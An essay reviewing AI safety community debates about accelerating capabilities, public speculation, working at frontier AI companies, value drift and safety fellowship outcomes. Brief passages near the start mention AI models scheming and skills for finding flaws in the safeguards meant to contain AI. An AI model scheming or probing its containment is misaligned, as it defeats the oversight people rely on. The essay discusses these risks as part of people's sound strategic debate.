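This is correct, but supporters can drop the claim about overlap. The defender imagined being one of the few living speakers of Ainu, a language from northern Japan. Such a person could make models far better at debating ethics in Ainu without improving how they debate it in English. So a skill can be neglected and easy to improve even if it is close to one companies have already worked on heavily. The comparison is a little too convenient, because a model that debates well in English lacks only the language, whereas conceptual reasoning may be a basic skill that many others rely on. The critic's evidence, that training on logic problems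 has improved models' mathematics, has the opposite weakness, because logic is much closer to mathematics than moral philosophy is to designing a more efficient model. The natural test would be to train a model on philosophy and measure whether it gets better at AI research.

The defender worried more about skills that would help AI take over but that companies aren't trying to train, such as finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain it. An outsider could advance those skills a lot because nobody else is working on them.

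williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that conceptual reasoning is itself one of these dangerous skills. On this view, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming. The supporters whom williawa criticizes had called scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines", but expected better reasoning to help safety more than it helped scheming. Neither side's case therefore rests mainly on how many days the work would take off timelines, and Christiano's rule would need another term for the danger of the skills themselves.

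### Speculating in public

People who discuss capabilities on forums often assume that professional researchers have already thought of anything they might say. *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) disputes this, arguing that some questions have so many parts and connections to other fields that experts leave plausible approaches unexplored. One example is prospect theory, which transformed economics with a new account of how people make risky choices. Its inventors came from outside economics, though they were professional psychologists. Cameron D. doesn't know what people should do about the problem and says the answer may be nothing.

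One alignment researcher thought that people who urge secrecy badly underestimate how hard it is to find an idea that advances capabilities much. The researcher argued that most machine learning papers make no real progress, even though their authors are trying to. Another commenter pointed out that a speculation is worth posting only if it might be correct and change what somebody does, so its author can't also argue that it's safe because it will have no effect. The same commenter worried that someone would soon ask a language model to search old forum posts for overlooked capabilities ideas. Most of what it found would be useless, but a company that could test ideas cheaply would need only a few good ones.

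## What refusal costs, and who should take machine learning roles

If refusing a capabilities job had no downside, it would be worth doing even to delay AGI by a few minutes. In *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried*, 307th argued that refusal has a large downside, because it keeps people who worry about AI risk out of the places where they could do something about it.

### Worried people inside AI companies

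In another discussion, 307th imagined that a fifth of all capabilities researchers were very worried about alignment and left together. 307th guessed that this would delay AGI by only 5–10%, which is close to what Christiano's ratio implies. If AGI were three years away, the delay would be about two to four months. But the researchers who stayed would be the ones who weren't worried, and by the time AGI was close they would be used to ignoring people who raised concerns about alignment.

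Byrnes accepted that if worried people stay away, the leading companies will still exist and a smaller share of their staff will care about the risk, but he added that the companies would presumably also make less progress. He was less sure how much good the worried staff do. 307th thought that people who take the risk very seriously would probably build the first AGI with "utmost caution". Byrnes replied that experts strongly disagree about whether even this would be enough to survive, and that companies could be much more cautious than they had been. Hubinger later admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which supports Byrnes because Anthropic employs many people who understand the danger.

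307th also expected withdrawal to hurt safety research. AI companies that worry about the risk hire alignment researchers, and in 2023 there were more qualified applicants than jobs. Researchers elsewhere have less computing power and weaker models to study, and the people building frontier systems are less likely to read their work. Byrnes doubted that alignment research needs the latest models. Another commenter thought the best alignment work is theoretical and that caution would do little harm. If this view is wrong and people act on it anyway, experimental alignment research slows down, but capabilities research slows down even more.

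The commenter's argument seems backwards when individuals withdraw. Worried people do most of the alignment research and only a small part of the capabilities research, so if they stop doing both, alignment research slows down much more. The argument works better for a company that halts its capabilities work, because its unworried employees stop too.

A company might also benefit from employing worried people without listening to them. One reader compared taking such a job to joining Shell to push for renewable energy. Critics say oil companies use their renewable projects to make new fossil fuel projects more acceptable, and AI companies could use their safety departments in the same way. The reader knew of no strong evidence on whether people can change such companies from the inside. The 80,000 Hours career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) advises against making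 influence over a company's culture a big reason to join, though it can be a bonus.

### Who vouches for the danger

According to 307th, withdrawal also makes government restrictions less likely. Outside the alignment community, people call capabilities research "AI research". If everyone who worries about catastrophe leaves the field, governments that consult its experts will hear that there is nothing to worry about. 307th pointed out that the Center for AI Safety put leading AI researchers at the top of the signatories to its statement on AI risk, ahead of Yudkowsky.

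One commenter thought this was at least partly backwards, because Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI professors who warn about the risk, gain a lot of credibility from not working at a top AI company. The commenter argued that people look less trustworthy when their salaries depend on building AGI. 307th answered that Russell and Bengio are credible because they published AI research, and that since the alignment community now discourages publishing it, new AI professors will tend to be people who don't care about the risk.

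The commenter replied that nobody had objected to the kind of research or writing that persuaded Russell and Bengio, and that Russell is one of the harshest critics of dangerous research. The commenter also thought a change in who becomes a professor would take decades to matter much. 307th expected it to take less time, but conceded that the biggest names had all been in the field for decades.

Russell and Bengio have both expertise and independence, so their example doesn't show which matters more. It does show that someone can become a respected expert without joining a frontier AI company. But anyone who starts an academic career now will probably gain a similar reputation too late if AGI is only a few years away. Coxon got public attention much faster by working at two frontier companies and then leaving.

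### How common the paralysis is

Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, was more concerned about what caution does to the safety community's culture. He hoped AI safety would become the community that knew the most about cutting-edge models, where talented researchers came to exchange ideas and build things for fun. He feared it would instead resemble the parts of the environmental movement that oppose nuclear power. His evidence included someone in an AI safety space calling his friend "worse than Hitler", and people hesitating to pay for ChatGPT because they felt it contributed to the problem.

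One reader who had hesitated in this way thought it was reasonable not to fund a company that many people blamed for accelerating the AI race. Ngo replied that the money was negligible and that people were really thinking about what their purchase would signal. He compared safety researchers who avoid the best models to hackers who boycott computers. The reader agreed that researchers should use the best models but pointed out that almost nobody is an AI researcher, and Ngo accepted this for the wider population. Another reader objected that one could just as easily call the technical community the failure and the activists the success, for example if the technical community made too little progress while drawing more talent into capabilities work.

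These are anecdotes about a few people. Nobody appears to have surveyed how many people turn down jobs or withhold research for fear of speeding AI up. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* has the closest evidence. It reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. Respondents generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities, but they wrongly expected the rest of the community to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible.

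So some researchers may hold back to avoid disapproval that most of their colleagues wouldn't feel. But the survey measured opinions, not what people had given up, and it would have missed anyone whom fear of disapproval had kept out of alignment research.

307th suggested several psychological reasons for excessive caution. One is loss aversion, which makes people fear making the risk worse more than they value reducing it. Another is status quo bias, which makes people feel responsible for harm they might do in a capabilities job but not for harm that might follow from refusing it. Fear also distorts people's estimates of uncertain effects. They readily believe that publishing a capabilities paper will make catastrophe more likely, but doubt that a worried researcher's reputation will help convince anyone else, even though both effects are indirect.

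There is a little evidence that temperament matters. In AE Studio's survey, alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, a tendency toward negative emotions, which AE Studio suggested might discourage them from bold but necessary work. An anxious person's estimate can still be correct.

Byrnes thought 307th had misunderstood the people 307th was diagnosing. They object to shorter timelines because they expect to have less time for safety research and for building better institutions. Many are also confident that the world would be better off if OpenAI had never existed, so they may condemn AI companies out of conviction rather than status quo bias. Byrnes suggested that some people follow a principle like "first, do no harm", or feel hypocritical building AGI on weekdays and campaigning against it on weekends.

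307th replied that people's trade-offs were bad on almost any view of how much a delay is worth. This is too strong, because taking a capabilities job to learn does more harm than good if Christiano's X is high enough. Byrnes's case-by-case approach avoids this mistake, but he found his own decisions about what to publish "super annoying and stressful" and expected never to know whether he had made them correctly.

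### Which roles the advisers would take

The advice from the experts who answered 80,000 Hours mostly depended on the type of work and the person's seniority. Expert 6 told students not to worry and to choose whatever project would teach them the most. Students will learn more about alignment from an alignment project, but most academic machine learning isn't aimed at the bottlenecks to AGI anyway.

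307th gave the example of someone considering a PhD in machine learning who worried about having to do capabilities research. Another person had advised them to make sure their research was unimportant. 307th thought this would damage their development, because students learn by testing ideas and finding that most don't work. A student who is afraid to test ideas might also become more worried about AGI, because they had never seen how often promising ideas fail. A critic replied that a student can learn without deliberately working on the most important capabilities problems, and can keep a dangerous result private. But keeping a result private is difficult for someone who needs publications to get a job.

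Expert 1 thought the skills a junior employee gains at an AI company probably outweigh the harm, and recommended a technical job there to people early in their careers if they would enjoy it more and be better at it than their alternatives. Expert 1 would probably change this advice if advancing capabilities by a month did much more harm than advancing alignment by a month did good. They also told applicants to ask about joining the safety team, since companies are often flexible. Expert 10 agreed that the benefits of such a job could easily outweigh one engineer's small effect on capabilities. Expert 4 supported taking the job only if the person took precautions against changing their mind for bad reasons.

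One alignment researcher recommended that people who can't get a safety job build applications, preferably at a company that isn't trying to create AGI. The researcher argued that safety organizations have too few mentors and too little money to train everyone interested. Another person doubted that the skills would transfer, having found that research on vision models contributed little to later work on language models beyond general programming skills.

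Expert 6 was stricter about work on AGI bottlenecks, such as better model architectures, optimizers or hardware, and told most people to avoid it. They thought public bottleneck research was probably harmful on balance, but not obviously so, since better models might also help alignment researchers. For alignment projects that affect a bottleneck, Expert 6 recommended talking to other people first, and expected most of these projects to go ahead.

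80,000 Hours thinks that building larger models speeds up AI the most, and that fine-tuning finished models or building applications speeds it up less. This part of its advice may be out of date, because companies now get much of their progress after pretraining, by training models to reason.

Senior roles can do more good and more harm. Expert 4 supported taking a very senior capabilities role to lobby for work on AI risk, but not a junior one. Expert 1 warned that some senior jobs, such as raising money for an AI company or creating hype about its results, greatly advance capabilities while teaching few skills useful for safety. They thought these jobs were probably bad unless the person strongly supported the company and shared its views on safety.

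Expert 11 judged capabilities jobs by whether the employee helps the major AI companies trust one another. They thought the risk depends mainly on whether the first few companies to build transformative AI can cooperate well enough to stop smaller, more reckless ones. In their view, a capabilities job is worthwhile if the employee honestly lowers, by about 1%, one company's estimate of the chance that another will betray it, but 0.1% might be too little. They also thought that anyone who discovers how to build AGI six months sooner should probably not tell their employer.

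An employee probably couldn't measure a 1% change in how much two companies trust each other. Expert 11 partly allowed for this by advising anyone who can't judge such social situations to stay out of capabilities research. If people took that advice seriously, very few would qualify for the research.

### What changed after 2023

80,000 Hours substantially revised its review of frontier AI companies in August 2024. It still calls the question of whether to work at them complicated, and it recommends some jobs there, particularly in safety research, governance and information security. But it tells readers to avoid most other roles, including capabilities research, marketing, fundraising and operations, unless they trust the company enough to "feel awesome" about helping it succeed.

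The revised review covers several events that make this trust harder to justify. In late 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he regained control after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety employees resigned the following spring, after OpenAI reportedly failed to give their team the computing power it had promised. However, Anthropic introduced a policy for managing the risks of more powerful models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later created similar ones, which supports the idea that a more responsible company can influence its competitors.

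80,000 Hours rejects the argument that a harmful job doesn't matter because someone else would take it. A company that offers someone a job probably thinks that person will do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries suggest that good candidates are scarce. 80,000 Hours also sees a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself.

Its critics think it is still too permissive. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* describes an email to 80,000 Hours complaining that its job board listed jobs that helped AI companies grow commercially. The organization removed one engineering job, but nine months later it still listed others, including jobs in product research and IT support.

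In 2026, 80,000 Hours put more emphasis on using influence quickly. Its *What should you do next?* tells frontier company employees that they have rare expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". One of its examples is a group of OpenAI employees whose concerns about the company's political activities led OpenAI to make clarifications and commitments. The other two are Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting organization. Both had left OpenAI, so their careers are better evidence for gaining experience there than for staying.

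### What the job can do to the person

Expert 4 mainly warned about value drift, a gradual change in someone's aims or beliefs caused by their surroundings rather than by arguments they would endorse. They imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers, comes to admire the systems they build, and eventually decides that people exaggerate AI risk. This person never hears an argument for that conclusion that would have convinced them at the start.

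Expert 1 noticed that people at capabilities companies tend to think alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and social pressure explained a lot of this. Optimists may also be more willing to join, which would produce the same pattern without anybody changing their mind. One person who worked at Google became much more positive about advertising after joining, and slowly returned to their earlier view after leaving. This is clearer evidence that working somewhere can change a person's views, though it is only one case.

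80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal of someone's views is unlikely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risk. Hubinger works at Anthropic and still thinks the danger is serious, so working at an AI company doesn't inevitably change a person's views. Colleagues might also change someone's mind with good arguments.

Money makes it harder to act on any remaining doubts. Frontier companies pay very well and often reward employees for staying longer. Before May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Employees who keep a stake in their company may later find it harder to get a job with a government or an independent evaluator.

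Employees may also convince themselves that their work is about safety when it isn't. One AI researcher feared that companies would fill up with people who "really care" about safety but feel pressure to describe ordinary capabilities work as relevant to it, which would give everyone a false sense of security. The researcher compared them to environmental scientists who study the roots of an arbitrary tree and say it might somehow help with climate change. Other climate scientists, by contrast, had estimated their chances of finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon from the air. To avoid this mistake, an employee could try to explain, step by step, how their project would prevent a catastrophe.

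The advisers recommended several safeguards:

- **Outside contacts.** Expert 4 told employees to keep friends who worry about AI risk and to keep reading research on it. Expert 1 preferred that alignment researchers spend part of their careers at AI companies and part elsewhere.
- **Freedom to leave.** Expert 10 recommended that employees constantly ask themselves whether they could switch to a job more focused on doing good. 80,000 Hours also advises them to keep savings outside the company.
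- **Attention to the company.** Expert 10 suggested spending at least 95% of working time on doing the job well, and the rest on understanding the company's decisions and objecting when necessary. Managers are more likely to listen to a high performer.
- **Attention to the role.** 80,000 Hours had heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles instead, and warns employees to notice if their work changes.

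Byrnes suggested that someone who joins OpenAI to promote safety should later check whether they are actually promoting it, and whether colleagues are pressuring them in ways they don't endorse. A person who has already drifted will probably judge this badly, so it is safer to also ask a friend outside the company.

### Learning the skills elsewhere

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Mowshowitz called it "indefensible and insane" for someone who shares his view of the danger to build frontier systems in order to gain experience or influence. He estimated that only hundreds or perhaps a few thousand people directly advance the frontier in dangerous ways, so anyone who needs experience with AI can get it somewhere else. He did say that people could reasonably do real safety work at an AI company they had investigated.

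In practice, 80,000 Hours is close to this position. It is wary of justifying a harmful job by the good it will let someone do later, because people can use that argument to excuse unethical behavior. It tells readers to try hard to find another way to build their skills, but it doesn't rule out harmful jobs entirely, because many good plans carry some risk of harm. It also thinks there are more good alternatives than there used to be, including government institutes, nonprofits, universities and companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier.

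Short timelines weaken the case for career capital further. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd said that some of the best forecasters he knew saw a 10% chance of AI automating AI research that year. He also cited Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Someone who spends two years learning at a capabilities job has eight years left to use what they learned if transformative AI is ten years away, but only one if it is three years away. Todd added that even people with no background in AI can move within a couple of months into operations, communications or policy jobs that help reduce AI risk.

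People who want to do technical research can also train in safety directly. MATS, one of the best-known programs, pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. In 2026, a commenter defended such programs by citing a MATS report that only 1.4% of alumni were working on capabilities. Another 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned), and 29% were doing independent alignment research.

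The 1.4% is one person out of 72, from a survey MATS conducted in early to mid 2024. Only 46% of alumni from its first four programs responded. MATS originally reported 7%, or five people, but excluded two who hadn't finished the program in time and two who had answered late. Keeping the two late answers would have made the figure three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considered this misleading because other alumni had also answered late. Alumni on safety teams at frontier companies generally counted themselves as working on alignment, which people who oppose all work at those companies would dispute.

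Other figures suggest that 1.4% is too low. Someone from MATS later wrote that its career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities, whereas the survey implies about 56. A review of more than 600 profiles from nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS, estimated that 4.5% of fellows worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams, though this estimate was made quickly and was partly subjective.

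By all of these figures, most people who train in safety don't end up in capabilities work. But people who apply to a safety program probably wanted safety jobs already, and nobody knows what they would have done without the program.
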